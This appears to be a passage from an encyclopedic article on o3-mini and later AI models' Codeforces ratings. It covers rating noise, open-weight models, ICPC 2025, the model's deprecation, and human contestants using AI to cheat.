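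Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Elo Lies*, measured this variation on a larger scale by running five newer models three times each on the same eight contests. One model's average rating differed by 349 points between runs. In a single Division 1 contest, a different model solved one problem in one run and none in another, which changed its rating by 1,348 points. Submitting a model's correct program before its failed ones, instead of after them, also raised its rating in a contest by as much as 394 points.

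The choice of contests can matter even more. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that one small model was rated above 2600 in one round but below 1000 in another, where it solved nothing even with eight attempts per problem. Averaging over many contests reduces the effect of these extremes. In Alibaba's test, most models' ratings had a standard deviation of 300 to 500 points across contests, but the average over 54 contests had an uncertainty of only about 50 points.

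With twelve contests, the same spread would leave an uncertainty of about 90 to 140 points. o3-mini may have varied less than the mostly weaker models in Alibaba's test, and some of the uncertainty would cancel out if OpenAI used the same contests in December and January. Even so, the 57-point rise from 2073 to 2130 could have happened by chance.

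## Cheap models and online contests after the release, 2025 to 2026

o3-mini was OpenAI's best small model for less than three months. On 16 April 2025 OpenAI released its successor, o4-mini, together with the full o3. On 5 August it added gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, open-weight reasoning models with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. A chart that OpenAI published for the gpt-oss models gives Codeforces ratings for all five. The table separates the ratings of models that could run code while solving a problem ("with tools") from those of models that could not.

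| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2073 | – |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2230 | 2516 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2463 | 2622 |
| o3 | – | 2706 |
| o4-mini | – | 2719 |

o3-mini's rating is comparable only with the others in its own column. There, gpt-oss-20b leads it by 157 points, enough to finish higher about 71% of the time. The lead shrinks to 100 points, or 64%, if o3-mini gets the 2130 that OpenAI reported at release. Setting o3-mini's 2073 against gpt-oss-20b's 2516 would give a lead of 443 points, but 286 of those come from letting gpt-oss-20b run code. Running code helped enough to put the smaller gpt-oss model with tools above the larger one without them.

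The 646-point gap between o4-mini and o3-mini also compares a model using tools with one that had none. Tools added 159 points to gpt-oss-120b's rating and 286 to gpt-oss-20b's. If they added a similar amount to o4-mini's, its lead over o3-mini without tools would be roughly 360 to 490 points. When OpenAI (2025) released o4-mini, it warned that scores on a mathematics exam achieved with a Python interpreter should not be compared with those of models without tools.

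### How small and how cheap

By August 2025, anyone with suitable hardware could download and run gpt-oss-20b, a model with a Codeforces rating above 2000, without paying OpenAI for each token. In 2026, other developers reported ratings for open-weight models of many sizes. Some of these models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which makes them faster and cheaper to run than their total size suggests.

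| Model | Total parameters | Used per token | Reported rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 8 billion | – | 940 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12 billion | 12 billion | 1659 |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 25.2 billion | 3.8 billion | 1718 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 30.7 billion | 30.7 billion | 2150 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 285 billion | 13 billion | 2816 (high effort), 3052 (maximum) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 2919 (high effort), 3206 (maximum) |
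| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | – | 3471 |

The Gemma ratings come from Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* model card, which describes the model and its test results. Only the largest Gemma model passed 2000. Its parameters take about 61 gigabytes at two bytes each, so it fits on one 80-gigabyte NVIDIA H100, a data-centre processor. According to Google's *Gemma 4* announcement, quantized versions, which store each parameter in fewer bits, run on consumer graphics cards. At four bits per parameter, the model would need about 15 gigabytes plus some working memory. Quantizing can make a model less accurate, so a quantized copy on a home computer may not perform at 2150.

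The model card lists a rating of 110 for the previous generation's Gemma 3 27B, which answered without first producing a chain of thought. The 2,040-point rise to Gemma 4 31B's 2150 therefore reflects both better training and the use of a long chain of thought. Google DeepMind labels the card's mathematics results "no tools" but does not state whether the models could run code on Codeforces, how many attempts they had or which contests it used. Gemma 4 31B's rating is close to o3-mini's 2130, but without those details the match could be a coincidence.

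NVIDIA documented its testing much better for a model of similar size, which has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion per token. According to *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the company ran it on 40 contests from January to July 2025, with and without Python, allowing up to eight submissions per problem and deducting points for expected penalties. The model would have placed high even in some Division 1 rounds. But the contests were at least eight months old when the paper appeared, so contamination is a greater worry than with new problems.

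DeepSeek reports ratings for its V4 models at two levels of effort, and the level affected the ratings more than model size did. V4-Flash at maximum effort was rated 133 points above the much larger V4-Pro at high effort. NVIDIA, which also distributes the models, lists their testing data as undisclosed.

V4.1-Flash, released on 10 September 2026, has a rating of 3471, according to Build Fast with AI, a company that reviews models. DeepSeek charges $0.15 per million new input tokens for it, about 86% less than o3-mini's $1.10, though output prices matter more for contest problems. The model is also free to download. The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model* reports that DeepSeek published it under the permissive MIT licence and began sending V4-Pro's traffic to it four days later, at the lower price. Despite its name, V4.1-Flash is not small. Even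 at four bits per parameter, it would need about 276 gigabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has.

### The highest ratings, and a live contest

The 3471 rating appears to be the highest on Codeforces that any developer has reported for a model. In February 2026, Google had reported 3455 for Gemini 3 Deep Think, a slower and more thorough reasoning mode (*A major update to Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reasoning mode*, 2026). The Codeforces user dhuamanilu pointed out that Google's model had no tools. A 16-point lead means finishing higher 52% of the time, so the two ratings are practically equal, even before allowing for differences in testing. DeepSeek lists GPT-5.4 at 3168 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 3052 in its own table.

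V4.1-Flash has a top contest rating, but it ranked 15th of 56 models overall, and first among open-weight models, when Vals AI (2026), an independent evaluator, tested it across a range of benchmarks. Developers do not report Codeforces ratings for every model, so a model without a published rating may be stronger in contests.

All of these ratings are simulated. The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), the main competition for university teams, gave a more direct comparison in September 2025. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Willison (2025), its system solved all 12 problems, while the best human team solved 11. The system got 11 problems right on its first submission and the hardest on its ninth. OpenAI used two general-purpose models, neither trained specifically for the contest. GPT-5, which was already public, solved 11 problems. An experimental model solved the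 last one and chose which of the two models' programs to submit.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 problems. Google DeepMind (2025) says that the model started ten minutes after the human teams, worked under the same five-hour limit, and solved eight problems within 45 minutes. ICPC ranks teams by problems solved, then by combined solving time. Gemini's total of 677 minutes would have put it second among the university teams.

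In early 2025, Sam Altman said that an internal OpenAI model ranked about 50th in the world at competitive programming, and that OpenAI might reach first place by the end of the year. The forecast came true that year at ICPC, a five-hour team contest, where OpenAI's system beat every human team. The Codeforces ratings published since then fall short of first place. The user "tourist" led the site with 3856 in early 2025, and a person with 3471 would have been seventh.

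Open-weight models made similar progress at the International Olympiad in Informatics, where o1-ioi had needed 10,000 submissions per problem to pass the gold-medal threshold in 2024. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached gold-medal level on the 2025 problems with gpt-oss-120b, as they report in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*. The results of their system, GenCluster, improved steadily as they gave it more computation. Anyone could download the model, but reaching gold with it was still expensive because GenCluster uses a great deal of computation on each problem.

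### The end of o3-mini

o3-mini left ChatGPT much earlier than it left OpenAI's API, the service through which developers build models into their own software. On 16 April 2025 OpenAI replaced it with o4-mini in the model menu for Plus, Pro and Team subscribers, and offered o4-mini to free users as well. Enterprise and education customers followed a week later.

Developers kept access to o3-mini for another 18 months. The day after o4-mini's release, Ted Sanders of OpenAI said the company expected the new model to be much better but did not want to withdraw one that developers still found useful (quoted in Willison, 2025). Some developers had tuned their prompts to o3-mini's quirks, and a better model could do worse on those prompts.

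On 22 April 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove o3-mini from the API on 23 October 2026, the date also listed in its *Deprecations*. o1 and o4-mini had the same shutdown date. By November OpenAI had dropped o3-mini from its list of upcoming shutdowns, which is consistent with a shutdown on schedule. OpenAI had already removed o4-mini from ChatGPT on 13 February, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

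Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks into a single index of capability. According to its *o3-mini* page, the model ranked second of 91 on that index when it came out and 124th of 240 by November 2026.

### Cheating and the rating system

Codeforces users were worried about AI in contests before o3-mini. When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, one participant in the discussion that sberens started called for a massive overhaul of the site's cheating detection and predicted "insane rating inflation" without one. Another thought that using AI did not yet count as cheating. That same month, Codeforces barred contestants from using AI to work out their solutions but still allowed uses such as translating a problem statement.

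A rule like this is hard to enforce online. One user in the same discussion pointed out that contestants could ask a model which algorithm a problem calls for and then write the code themselves. The user estimated that a contestant at the 1000 level could then solve problems rated 1800. Because the contestant would have written the program, comparing it with known AI-written programs would reveal little.

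The complaints continued with each stronger model. After the December 2024 preview, one user claimed that people had already submitted o1-mini's programs during contests and performed at a 2200 level. On the day o3-mini came out, another wrote that free access had broken the rating system and that contests should be unrated until the site found a solution. These posts show what contestants feared, and perhaps what some had seen, but not how common cheating was.

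Codeforces ratings are a poor measure of cheating. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of AI use and skill among elite programmers, points out that the ratings are relative, so they do not change if everyone improves by the same amount. The site also corrects for inflation. Widespread cheating could therefore leave the average rating almost unchanged.

Cheating with AI would harm honest contestants by lowering their ratings. Suppose a contestant expected to place 100th performs exactly as expected, but 44 lower-rated contestants use AI and finish ahead. The honest contestant places 144th. The geometric mean of 100 and 144 is 120, so their rating falls halfway to that of someone expected to place 120th. If the same people cheat in every round, their ratings rise until their expected places are ahead of the honest contestant's, who then stops losing points to them. Cheats who keep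 opening new accounts would prevent that adjustment.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* looks at a different effect of AI, examining whether contestants whose work shows a stronger "AI-prompt signature" fall behind their peers. This could happen if relying on AI kept them from developing their own skill. For the informatics olympiad and ICPC, which have no rating comparable to Codeforces', the study uses points scored or problems solved, adjusted for the difficulty of each year's problems. Absolute scores can reveal a general rise or fall in skill that relative ratings would hide.

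Even a clear jump in suspicious results in February 2025 would be hard to attribute to free access to o3-mini. DeepSeek-R1 had come out eleven days before o3-mini, paying ChatGPT users had been able to use o1-mini since September 2024, and free users also got o4-mini within three months of o3-mini's release.

### Can contests survive?

Some contestants hoped that better problems would limit AI's effect on contests. A problem-setter in the discussion that sberens started welcomed the end of standard problems, which need only a known technique, and wanted more problems that take several steps of reasoning. The problem-setter also thought contests for beginners could not continue unchanged without disadvantaging people who lacked access to o1-mini.

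The problem-setter also doubted that generating 1,000 programs and narrowing them down to ten would ever produce a grandmaster, because the chance of a correct program falls exponentially with the number of steps. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, only one program in 1,024 will be correct. But o3 generated 1,162 programs per problem, which would give it a 68% chance of at least one correct program even at those odds. Better training also raises the odds at each step. Three months after the problem-setter's comment, OpenAI reported a rating of 2727 for o3, well above the grandmaster threshold.

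Some later evidence supports the idea of AI-resistant problems. In December 2025, *Nemotron-Cascade* reported that NVIDIA's 14-billion-parameter model did well on standard techniques and long implementations but often struggled when it had to experiment with small cases and form a hypothesis. Problems that require such experimentation may help against small models that run at home. They offer little protection against models rated above 3400, since a problem hard enough to stop those models would also stop nearly all human contestants.

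Others expect contests to survive even if models can solve the problems. When Astaaaaaa asked on Codeforces whether o3-mini and o3 meant the end of online contests, the user who wrote the most popular reply said that technology alone would not end them, though repeated dishonesty might damage them. The user described competitive programming as a sport whose players should respect the rules, not as a way to improve a résumé. Several users compared it to chess, which people still play and watch decades after computers surpassed human players. Sceptics replied that chess has an audience that programming contests lack, and that sponsors might leave if a high rating no longer helped them find good programmers to hire.

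The chess comparison is strongest for contests held in person, where organisers can control which computers people use. At ICPC in 2025, Google's system worked in a separate online environment and would have placed second, but only the university teams competed for official places. An online rating depends much more on trust, and employers have good reason to give it less weight than before.
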